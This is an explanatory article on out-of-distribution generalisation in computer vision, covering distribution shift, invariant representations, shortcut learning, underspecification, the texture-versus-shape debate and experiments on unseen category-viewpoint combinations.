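# Out-of-distribution generalisation and invariant representations in deployed computer vision

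## What does it mean for a vision model to generalise out of distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to stay accurate on data drawn from a different distribution than its training data. In computer vision, the distribution describes which images occur, how often, and with which labels. A car's cameras capture weather and streets that were not in the training images, and a face recogniser has to handle new lighting, angles and people. The loss of accuracy can be very large. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), describes an early test by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier recognised people with 99.6% accuracy on images from its own dataset but only 11.8% on images from another.

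In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in an image and name it, on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. One detector, YOLO11m, scored 0.639 out of 1 for finding people in clear daytime images, 0.573 in fog, 0.488 in rain and 0.418 at night. The paper attributes the drop to the environment alone, but its design cannot establish this because BDD100K and ACDC may also differ in scenery, cameras and mix of objects.

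*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment that varies only the fog. A drone detector trained on clear images scored 0.567 under a clear sky, but its score fell steeply at the lightest fog levels and was close to zero by level 5 on a scale from 0 to 9. Training on an equal mix of clear and foggy images improved the score at every fog level, but it still fell to 0.093 in the densest fog, and the clear-sky score dropped to 0.515.

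### The same-distribution assumption

Most training methods assume that the images a model processes in deployment come from the same distribution as its training images. Observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from one distribution and none depends on the others. Muandet and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, call the i.i.d. assumption the most fundamental in machine learning and note that it is often violated in practice.

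The assumption enters through the quantity that training minimises. What a developer wants is a low risk, meaning a low expected error over all the images the model will ever see. Nobody can compute that, so ordinary training minimises the average error on the n training images instead. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write this empirical risk as

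R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the model and L a penalty for a wrong answer. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With enough images the average comes close to the true risk on the distribution that supplied them, and the formula contains no term for any other. It also weights conditions by how often they occur. If 95 training images in 100 show clear weather, errors in fog make up at most a twentieth of the cases in the average, and a model can neglect fog at little cost.

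Researchers divide data into domains, each a set of images gathered under one set of conditions, for instance all the images from one city or one camera. Papers on invariant risk minimisation call these "environments". *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes of condition, treats each domain d as a distribution P_d and the training data as a mixture, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where the weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d. Problems can arise in use if the weights change, so that a condition rare in training becomes common, or if a domain appears that had no weight in training.

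Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains to do well on another that supplied no training data. Domain adaptation is easier because the developer also has images, usually unlabelled, from the domain where the model will be used.

### What a representation should keep and what it should ignore

A nuisance factor changes an image without changing the correct answer. Fog, for example, changes how a street looks but not whether a pedestrian is in it. Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. Rotation is a nuisance for a program that names tools on a workbench, but not for one that reads digits, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

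A neural network does not decide directly from pixels. It first computes a representation, a vector of numbers that summarises the image, and its last layer decides from that vector. If the vector for a pedestrian in fog equals the vector for the same pedestrian in sunshine, the last layer must give the same answer to both. This property is invariance. For a representation f and a set of nuisance changes T it reads

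f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and every T in the set.

Equivariance is a looser requirement than invariance. The representation may change when the input changes, but only in a predictable way. Formally, f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T transforms the input x and T′ is a known operation on the representation f(x). Invariance is the case where T′ does nothing. If a pedestrian appears 40 pixels further to the right, a detector should still output the same label, which requires invariance to position, but it should also move the bounding box, which requires equivariance.

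Invariance on its own is easy to achieve and worth nothing. A network that outputs the same vector for every image satisfies f(Tx) = f(x) perfectly and cannot tell a pedestrian from an empty road. The missing condition is sufficiency: the representation must keep everything in the image that bears on the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, express both conditions through mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a tells about b. For an image x, label y, nuisance n and representation z:

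- z is sufficient when I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that no information about the label is lost;
- z is invariant when I(z; n) = 0, so that z carries no trace of the nuisance.

The constant vector has I(z; y) = 0 and fails the first condition whenever the image contains any information about the label. Achille and Soatto also prove that, for a sufficient representation, I(z; n) is at most I(z; x) − I(x; y), which is the information the representation holds about the image beyond what the label requires. A network that discards this surplus therefore becomes invariant to n.

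Achille and Soatto's theorem applies only to nuisances, which they define as statistically independent of the label. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on pavements, the pavement is informative about the label in those images, so the theorem does not imply that the network will discard it.

Sufficiency also limits how invariant a representation can be. Fog can be so thick that a street with a pedestrian (x₁) and the same street without one (x₂) give the same grey image. Then Tx₁ = Tx₂, where T adds the fog. A representation f that is invariant to this fog must satisfy f(x₁) = f(Tx₁) = f(Tx₂) = f(x₂), so it cannot distinguish the two streets even in clear weather. The drone detector scored low in the densest fog even after training on such fog. This is consistent with the limit, although a better network might have found more drones in the same images.

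### Four ways in which conditions change

*The look of the images changes.* Under covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes, while the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when contrast and brightness differ. Wiles and colleagues distinguish conditions that are rare in training from conditions that are absent. For absent conditions, they require the training data to include several values of the factor that changes, such as several times of day, because a model trained on only one value has no data from which to learn that the factor is irrelevant.

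*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines label shift as a change in p(y), the share of each class, while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays constant. In the counts published by Mahin and colleagues, people make up about 10% of the labelled objects in the clear training images and 29% in the night images, while trucks fall from over 4% to under 1%. The best guess for a blurred shape that could be a person or a post depends on how common people are, so a model that still uses the proportions from the clear images will guess "person" too rarely at night. The night images also look different, so this is label shift mixed with covariate shift, as changes outside the laboratory usually are.

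*The link between image and label changes.* In concept shift, p(y|x) itself differs. For example, annotators in one city might label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian, while those in another label the same sight as a rider. The same image then has two correct labels, and no invariant representation can determine which one applies.

More often, the shift breaks the link between the label and a single feature. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes training data in which all squares are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, and test data in which every shape comes in every colour. Colour is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. A representation of either colour or shape alone is sufficient for the training images, and nothing in ERM favours shape. A network that relies on colour classifies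 every training image correctly, but only a third of the test images. Reliance on such features is called shortcut learning.

*Known factors appear in unseen combinations.* The training data include every colour and every shape, but not the combination being tested. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) define this setting precisely in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Two factors with n values each form a grid of n² pairs. Training includes k pairs for each value, and the test uses all the others. With four shapes, four colours and k = 2, a network trains on eight pairs and is tested on the other eight. The red squares and blue hearts above are the extreme case, k = 1, in which the training data are not enough to distinguish shape from colour. Larger datasets do not solve the problem, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of values. Uselis and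 colleagues found that even LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, rarely or never contains plausible pairs such as a melted apple.

OOD detection and adversarial attacks are related subjects that share this vocabulary. In OOD detection, a system has to recognise that an input is unfamiliar. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) ties this task to classes absent from training, for which the model has no correct label to give, whereas OOD generalisation requires the correct label despite the change. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts adversarial attacks among covariate shifts, but an opponent computes these changes to make a model fail, unlike changes caused by weather or cameras.

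### How to measure the loss

In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on fresh images from the training distribution, and OOD accuracy is the same share on images from another. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Accuracy suits tasks with one answer per image, and other tasks need other scores:

- Mean intersection over union (mIoU), for programs that label every pixel, divides the pixels that prediction and truth both assign to a class by the pixels that either assigns to it, and averages over classes.
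- Mean average precision (mAP), for detectors, combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of objects found, across all confidence levels, and averages over classes.

Face recognition has its own error rates, which depend on a matching threshold. Even two mAP figures may not be comparable. Mahin and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5 (mAP50), whereas the drone study averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter.

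The gap is hard to interpret because the two test sets may differ in difficulty. Koh and colleagues discuss detectors that are trained to find wheat heads in European fields and then used in North American ones. If the wheat grows more densely in the new fields, any detector will do worse there, even one trained on those fields. They therefore keep the test images fixed and change the training data. On their wheat benchmark, a model whose training included some images from the test regions reached 63.3%, while a model trained without them reached 49.6%, so the missing training data account for the 13.7-point difference. Mahin and colleagues make no such comparison, and part of the drop they report at night may occur because people are harder to see in the dark.

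The measurements from Koh and colleagues come from models of around 2020 and are now out of date. The researchers also chose datasets where the drop in performance was large. They list object recognition across locations in BDD100K, a driving dataset, among the changes of condition that caused no appreciable drop.

A model's average score can hide poor performance on one group. YOLO11m's mean score over cars, buses, trucks and people was slightly higher in fog (0.688) than in clear weather (0.682), because it scored better on buses and trucks but worse on people. The fog set contained only 23 buses. Worst-group accuracy guards against hidden failures by reporting accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. When Koh and colleagues tested a model on identifying land use in satellite images, it was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its worst-group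 accuracy was 32.8%.

The choice of test images matters as much as the score. A random split gives the test set the same mixture of domains as the training set, and a test image may be nearly identical to a training image taken during the same drive. Holding out a whole domain for testing removes these near-duplicates. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, a developer trains on three styles and tests on the fourth. The result applies only to that fourth style, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable if the developer used test-domain images to choose the model's settings.

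*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) shows how much a model's score can depend on how the dataset is split. Lilja and colleagues tested models that map lanes and road edges from a car's sensors. The standard split of nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, separates recordings by time. This is stricter than shuffling, but about 80% of the validation images and 85% of the test images were still taken within five metres of a training image. On a new split with no streets shared between training and evaluation, the best camera-based model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP. On Argoverse 2, a larger dataset with less overlap, it fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Newer models may lose less, but the overlap is a property of the dataset and inflates their scores too. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9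 points on the standard split, but by at most 0.7 on streets absent from its training data.

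## Why do models trained on limited data fail under new conditions?

Ordinary training (ERM) rewards any feature that predicts the label in the training images, even a spurious one. In a standard example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

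Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 500 photographs of cows, 95% of them standing on grass, and 500 of camels, 95% of them standing on sand. The background indicates the right animal in 950 of the 1,000 images. The animal's shape does so in only 900, because some animals are partly hidden or face the camera. The developer then tests the classifier on photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels stand on grass.

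| Cue the classifier uses | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

Combining background and shape does not help. If their errors are independent, the two cues disagree on 140 training images, and the background is right on 95 of these and shape on 45. The rule with the lowest training error therefore always follows the background. The developer would see no warning, because a test on fresh images from the same sources would also give about 95% accuracy. More photographs of the same kind would not change the rule. The developer would have to add enough cows on sand and camels on grass for the background to be right less than 90% of the time.

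*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks would be missing if the network examined patients before a doctor did. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of such shortcut learning. Benchmarks such as Waterbirds and Colored MNIST create such shortcuts on purpose by tying bird types to backgrounds and digits to colours.

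### Wild animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Beery, Van Horn and Perona used camera traps to measure the effect of a new place without the influence of a photographer's choices. These cameras stay in one spot and take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 animal classes from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers trained on images taken on even-numbered days at ten sites and used one other site to choose settings. To compare familiar and new sites, they tested on images from odd-numbered days at the ten training sites and on images from the remaining nine sites. Because all the sites are in the same region, the species stay largely the same while the surroundings change.

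| Input to the classifier | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal only, cropped | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removes most of the background and halves the error, but the error at new sites is still more than twice the error at familiar ones, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. A crop still shows the effects of lighting, camera angle and camera type (some cameras used infrared and others a white flash). Each site also had its own mix of species, so a network could reduce its training error by linking the look of a site to the animals common there. The experiment does not separate these causes. Label shift is an unlikely cause because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets.

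More images from the same sites helped little. Accuracy on cropped images of animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images per site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap between training sites and new sites to narrow with many more than ten.

Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying their species. One detector scored 77.1 mAP at familiar sites and 70.2 at new ones. Using the most confident detection from each burst of pictures nearly closed the gap (84.8 against 84.1). In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed using a general animal detector everywhere and training a species classifier for each new region on a small set of local labels.

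The 2018 error rates come from Inception-v3, an old network, and do not describe current models. But researchers still treat the problem as open. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a wildlife model meant to be invariant to geography, and tests it using the same collection together with pictures from the African savanna.

### Why a network may ignore a reliable feature

In the cow example, the background was the more accurate cue. In many real photographs, shape identifies the animal almost perfectly, but networks often use the background even though they could reach zero training error without it.

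Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple decision rules. They call a feature simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces is enough to get the best accuracy from it. In one experiment, they joined two pictures into each training image: a handwritten 0 above a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. A network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. The researchers then trained four types of network on the joined images and tested them after replacing one half of each image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the vehicles had essentially no effect on the outputs, while replacing the digits reduced the predictions to chance. The networks had become invariant to the vehicles, even though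 the vehicles were informative about the label.

The bias towards simple features persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah and colleagues made synthetic data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex features that each allowed 100%. Small networks scored about 95% on this data, and about 50% once the researchers randomised the simple feature. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent from training, so they were able to learn the complex features.

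This evidence comes from artificial data, and Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real photographs are also simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that researchers rely on such data because "feature" has no general and rigorous definition, and joined images make the features easy to identify. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, the bias can harm performance on a group of images that is more complex for the model to learn.

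### Geometric and statistical skews in a linear classifier

A spurious feature can influence a classifier even if it is no simpler than the reliable feature and less accurate. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show this for a linear classifier,

h(x) = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp x_sp + b.

Here x_inv describes the animal's shape, which perfectly separates cows from camels, and x_sp is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the classifier predicts "cow" when h(x) is positive.

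Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. If it ran forever, it would under certain conditions approach the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that satisfy y·h(x) ≥ 1 for every training image. In the simplest case, x_inv is a single number, 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. With b = 0, the condition becomes w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 for cows on grass and w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1 for cows on sand. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0, so the max-margin classifier does not use the background, even if only one cow in a thousand stands on sand.

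*Geometric skew.* Real images differ in how clearly they show an animal's shape. Nagarajan and colleagues found, for handwritten digits and small photographs, that a classifier without the spurious feature needs larger weights as the training set grows. They suspect that larger sets contain more hard cases. The animals on their usual background form a large group, and the exceptions form a small one, which will tend to have fewer hard cases. Some invented numbers show the consequence:

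1. Let the least clear cow on grass have a shape value of 0.25, and the least clear cow on sand a value of 1. The camels mirror these values.
2. A classifier that uses only shape needs 0.25 w_inv ≥ 1, so w_inv must be at least 4.
3. A classifier that also uses the background needs 0.25 w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 and w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_inv = 1.6 and w_sp = 0.6. The length of this weight vector is about 1.7, well below 4, so this is the max-margin classifier.
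4. In use, a cow with a shape value of 0.25 appears on sand. Its score is 1.6 × 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier answers "camel".

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let r be the length of the smallest shape-only weight vector for the exceptions, divided by the length of the smallest one for all the images. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r = 1/4 and the bounds are 0 and 3. As exceptions become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound rises to 1, which is enough for a change of background to reverse the model's answers. If the exceptions are as numerous and as hard as the other examples, r approaches 1 and the background weight must shrink to 0.

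Statistical skew is a separate problem that arises because training stops after a finite time. In the simplest case, the shape value is 1 for every cow, and p is the share of animals on their usual background. All the weights start at zero, so every image has the same influence on the first step. This step changes the shape weight w_inv in proportion to 1 and the background weight w_sp in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.95, the background weight is 0.9 times the shape weight after this step.

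The shape weight should eventually become much larger than the background weight, but it grows very slowly. Under the exponential loss exp(−y·h(x)), an image has less influence the more confidently the classifier gets it right. The background weight settles where the two groups balance, at p·exp(−w_sp) = (1 − p)·exp(w_sp). This gives w_sp = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.5 for p = 0.95. The shape weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time t, so the ratio of background to shape falls as 1/ln t. Halving the ratio requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The classifier still gets all four combinations of animal and background right in this simple case, but the remaining background weight can change its answer when an animal's shape is less clear.

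To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every image appeared once with each value of a spurious feature. They then duplicated the images in which the feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. This changed the frequencies in the data but not its geometry. Networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

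The theorems cover only linear classifiers under strict assumptions, such as a background that takes only two values and is independent of shape within each class. Classifiers can also fail because of a feature that has no link to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to every training photograph, then made the line brighter in testing, as a camera fault might. A network's accuracy dropped by at least 27%. They conclude that classifiers fail through several mechanisms even in simple tasks, so one remedy may not address them all.

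### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which means the training data alone does not determine which features a network uses. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with nearly the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. The random seed, a number that fixes random choices in training such as the initial weights, can affect which of these models a developer gets.

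In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so a copy could easily score 18% or 22%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not help identify the more robust copies, since the confidence interval for every correlation between ordinary accuracy and robustness included zero.

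Individual answers varied more than the averages. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions.

A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, showed the same pattern. Its standard deviation across runs was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with very low contrast, though the runs also differed in the type of random initialisation. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Their results varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test images. The comparison used only 287 images from the new camera, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

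The seed explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by two or three. On brightened images, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 points. Underspecification therefore only partly explains OOD failure. It mainly makes it hard to choose between models, because a developer who compares them only on ordinary test images cannot tell which will be more accurate with a new camera.

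### Do networks recognise texture instead of shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that classifying objects by texture rather than shape is a widespread shortcut in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The researchers made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks sort them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other CNNs.

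Models can classify many ImageNet images by a shortcut, using small patches without information about how they fit together. A modified ResNet-50 limited in this way to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the images, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape in 81% of cases. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs under most image distortions, though not under blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was lower, at 60.2% instead of 76.1%, but training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised it to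 76.7%. The same architecture could therefore learn to use shape when texture didn't predict the class.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict test does not isolate texture. The elephant skin also carries colour and fragments of shape, and it covers the background as well as the animal, so texture takes up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A more basic objection is that a forced choice shows which cue wins when two conflict, but a network may depend on a different cue in normal images.

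Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original images.

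| Viewer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 tolerated smoothing well and shuffling badly, the opposite of what would be expected from a network that used only fine texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. Modern training reduced this reliance, and CLIP came close to the human results. However, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two newer CNNs, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle.

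The table does not compare the cues on equal terms. By the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the larger drop from shuffling may partly reflect a stronger disturbance. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which could make the newer networks look more robust to shuffling.

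The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Some of what they call texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both experiments show that older CNNs relied more than people do on small parts of the image and less on how the parts fit together. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that CNNs inherently favour texture, since ResNet-50 behaves differently when it is trained differently.

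A preference for shape doesn't ensure OOD accuracy either. Burgert and colleagues cite Mummadi and colleagues (2021), who found that training on repainted images can improve robustness independently of any preference for shape, and Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicts generalisation. The useful cue also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy far more than it did for ordinary photographs. Farmland and housing differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so a land-use classifier that ignored texture would discard information it needs.

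## When do networks recognise objects in combinations of viewpoint and lighting they never saw?

The camera-trap experiment measured the effect of a new place, but it could not separate lighting from camera angle or camera type. Researchers can separate these factors if they make the images themselves by rendering 3D models or photographing objects on a turntable. They then know the viewpoint and lighting of every image and can leave chosen combinations out of training.

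### A grid of car models and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, arranged their images in a grid with one row for each category of object and one column for each viewpoint. Their most realistic dataset consists of rendered street scenes with five car models. It divides the quarter turn from a car's front to its side into five viewpoints of 18 degrees each, which gives 25 cells. The experiment has four steps:

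1. Hold out five cells, one in each row and each column. Images from these cells serve only for testing.
2. Choose some of the other 20 cells for training, with equal numbers in every row and column.
3. Train on about 3,400 images in total, however many cells they come from. More cells therefore means fewer images per cell.
4. Test whether the network can name both the car model and the viewpoint in the held-out cells.

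Every car model and every viewpoint appears in training, so only the combination is new. For example, a network might train on a Ford Thunderbird from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer from the side, and then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

Madan and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out combinations rose as the training images covered more combinations, even though the number of images stayed the same. This was true for the rendered cars, photographs of toy vehicles, and handwritten digits that varied in size and position. Accuracy on the training combinations fell somewhat, because each category now varied more. To check whether the gain came only from having training viewpoints closer to the held-out one, the researchers started with the nearest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the held-out combinations still rose.

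Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, measured the effect using the same kind of grid, again with a fixed number of training images. Their four datasets included ten rendered cars seen from ten directions, and five objects, such as a cup and a stuffed dolphin, that a robotic arm photographed under five lighting conditions. When training covered only two viewpoints or lighting conditions per object, the fewest tested, ResNet-18 was less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones by 20 to 70 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 40 to almost 80 according to a figure caption. When training covered about half of the combinations, the loss was 10 to 50 points. For the rendered cars and the objects under changing light, it was still more than 10 points when each object lacked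 only one viewpoint or lighting condition.

### Separate networks for category and viewpoint

A developer who needs both the car model and the viewpoint can train one network for both tasks or a separate network for each. In the shared design, one set of layers computes a single representation, and two small output layers use it to name the car model and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues found that the shared design matched or slightly outperformed separate networks on new images of combinations seen in training. Separate networks did better by a wide margin on combinations held out of training, for all five types of network tested. Designs that shared only the early layers scored between the two, and accuracy on held-out combinations fell steadily as the tasks shared more layers.

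A pair of separate networks still did much better than a shared network with eight times as many units, so size does not explain the advantage. The same pattern appeared on rotated digits in two networks designed to be equivariant to rotation.

A likely reason is that viewpoint is a nuisance factor in naming the car but the correct answer in the other task. A shared representation cannot be invariant to viewpoint and still be sufficient for both tasks, whereas separate networks can each discard the information that their own task does not require.

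### Selective and invariant units

Madan and colleagues looked for this difference in single units, each of which contributes one number to a layer's output. They averaged a unit's activity over the images in each cell of the grid and rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. The unit's preferred category is the one with the highest average activity. Let â be its average activity for that category and ā its average for all the others. Two scores then describe the unit:

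- selectivity, S = (â − ā) / (â + ā), which is 1 when the unit is active only for its preferred category;
- invariance, I = 1 − (max − min), where max and min are its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints.

The specialisation score is √(S·I), where S is selectivity and I is invariance. Suppose a unit's activity for the Thunderbird is 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9 from the five viewpoints, and averages 0.1 for the other cars. Then S = (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, I = 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8, and the specialisation score is 0.8. A unit whose activity is 1 for the Thunderbird from the front and 0 from the side has I = 0, so its score is 0 however selective it is. Units can also specialise in a viewpoint, by being selective for it and invariant to the car model.

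The median specialisation score rose as training covered more cells, and it was higher in separate networks than in shared ones. Invariance differed much more than selectivity. In the shared network, about half of the units specialised in category and half in viewpoint, but less strongly than units in the separate networks.

Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The score and the test accuracy are also not fully independent, because the activity grid includes the held-out cells. If a unit for the Thunderbird is inactive when the car appears from the held-out side, its invariance score drops, and the network is more likely to misname the car. The experiment with digits in different positions provides more direct evidence. When the researchers removed the network's final pooling step, which makes the representation less sensitive to position, its accuracy at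 naming digits in held-out combinations fell to the baseline.

### Three ways to encourage invariance

Sakai and colleagues tested whether changes in training could improve accuracy on new combinations, and whether more specialised units accompanied the improvement. They compared three changes with ordinary training:

- *Late stopping.* Training ran for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100. Accuracy on familiar combinations had already levelled off by then, but accuracy on new ones often kept rising.
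- *Tuned batch normalisation.* Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer, partly by means of a running average. A setting called momentum controls how slowly this average changes, and the default value of 0.99 was too high in almost every case.
- *Invariance loss.* The quantity that training minimises gains an extra term, λ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, where g is the output of a late layer, x and x′ are two training images of the same category, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network is penalised for representing them differently.

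Across four datasets and three levels of coverage, the invariance loss improved accuracy on new combinations in 11 of 12 cases, and the other two methods each did so in 9 of 12. Late stopping gave the largest gain, 22.2 points. For the objects under changing light, the invariance loss added about 20 points at medium coverage. Using all three methods together beat ordinary training in only 5 of 12 cases.

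Specialisation and accuracy on new combinations were closely correlated across all these networks (r = 0.891). Accuracy rose in 23 of the 26 cases where a method raised the specialisation score and in 6 of the 10 where it did not, but the second group is too small to rule out chance. The six improvements without a higher score suggest that a network can also gain accuracy in some other way, although Sakai and colleagues caution that their score may have missed some invariance.

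The gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. Sakai and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate and λ by measuring accuracy on new combinations in a trial run. A developer without images of the new combinations cannot do this.

### More images or more combinations?

Madan and Sakai kept the number of images fixed, so their results don't show whether a much larger dataset could make up for missing combinations. Uselis and colleagues tested this by quadrupling the training set, to as many as 120,000 images for some datasets. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

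This was an especially hard case, however, because each factor had three values and each value appeared with only one value of the other factor (k = 1), like the red squares and blue hearts in the earlier example. In less extreme cases, Madan and colleagues chose the size of each training set by adding images until accuracy on the held-out cells stopped improving, at about 3,400 images for the rendered cars and 70,000 for the toy vehicles. Beyond that point, accuracy on those cells improved only when the training set included new combinations.

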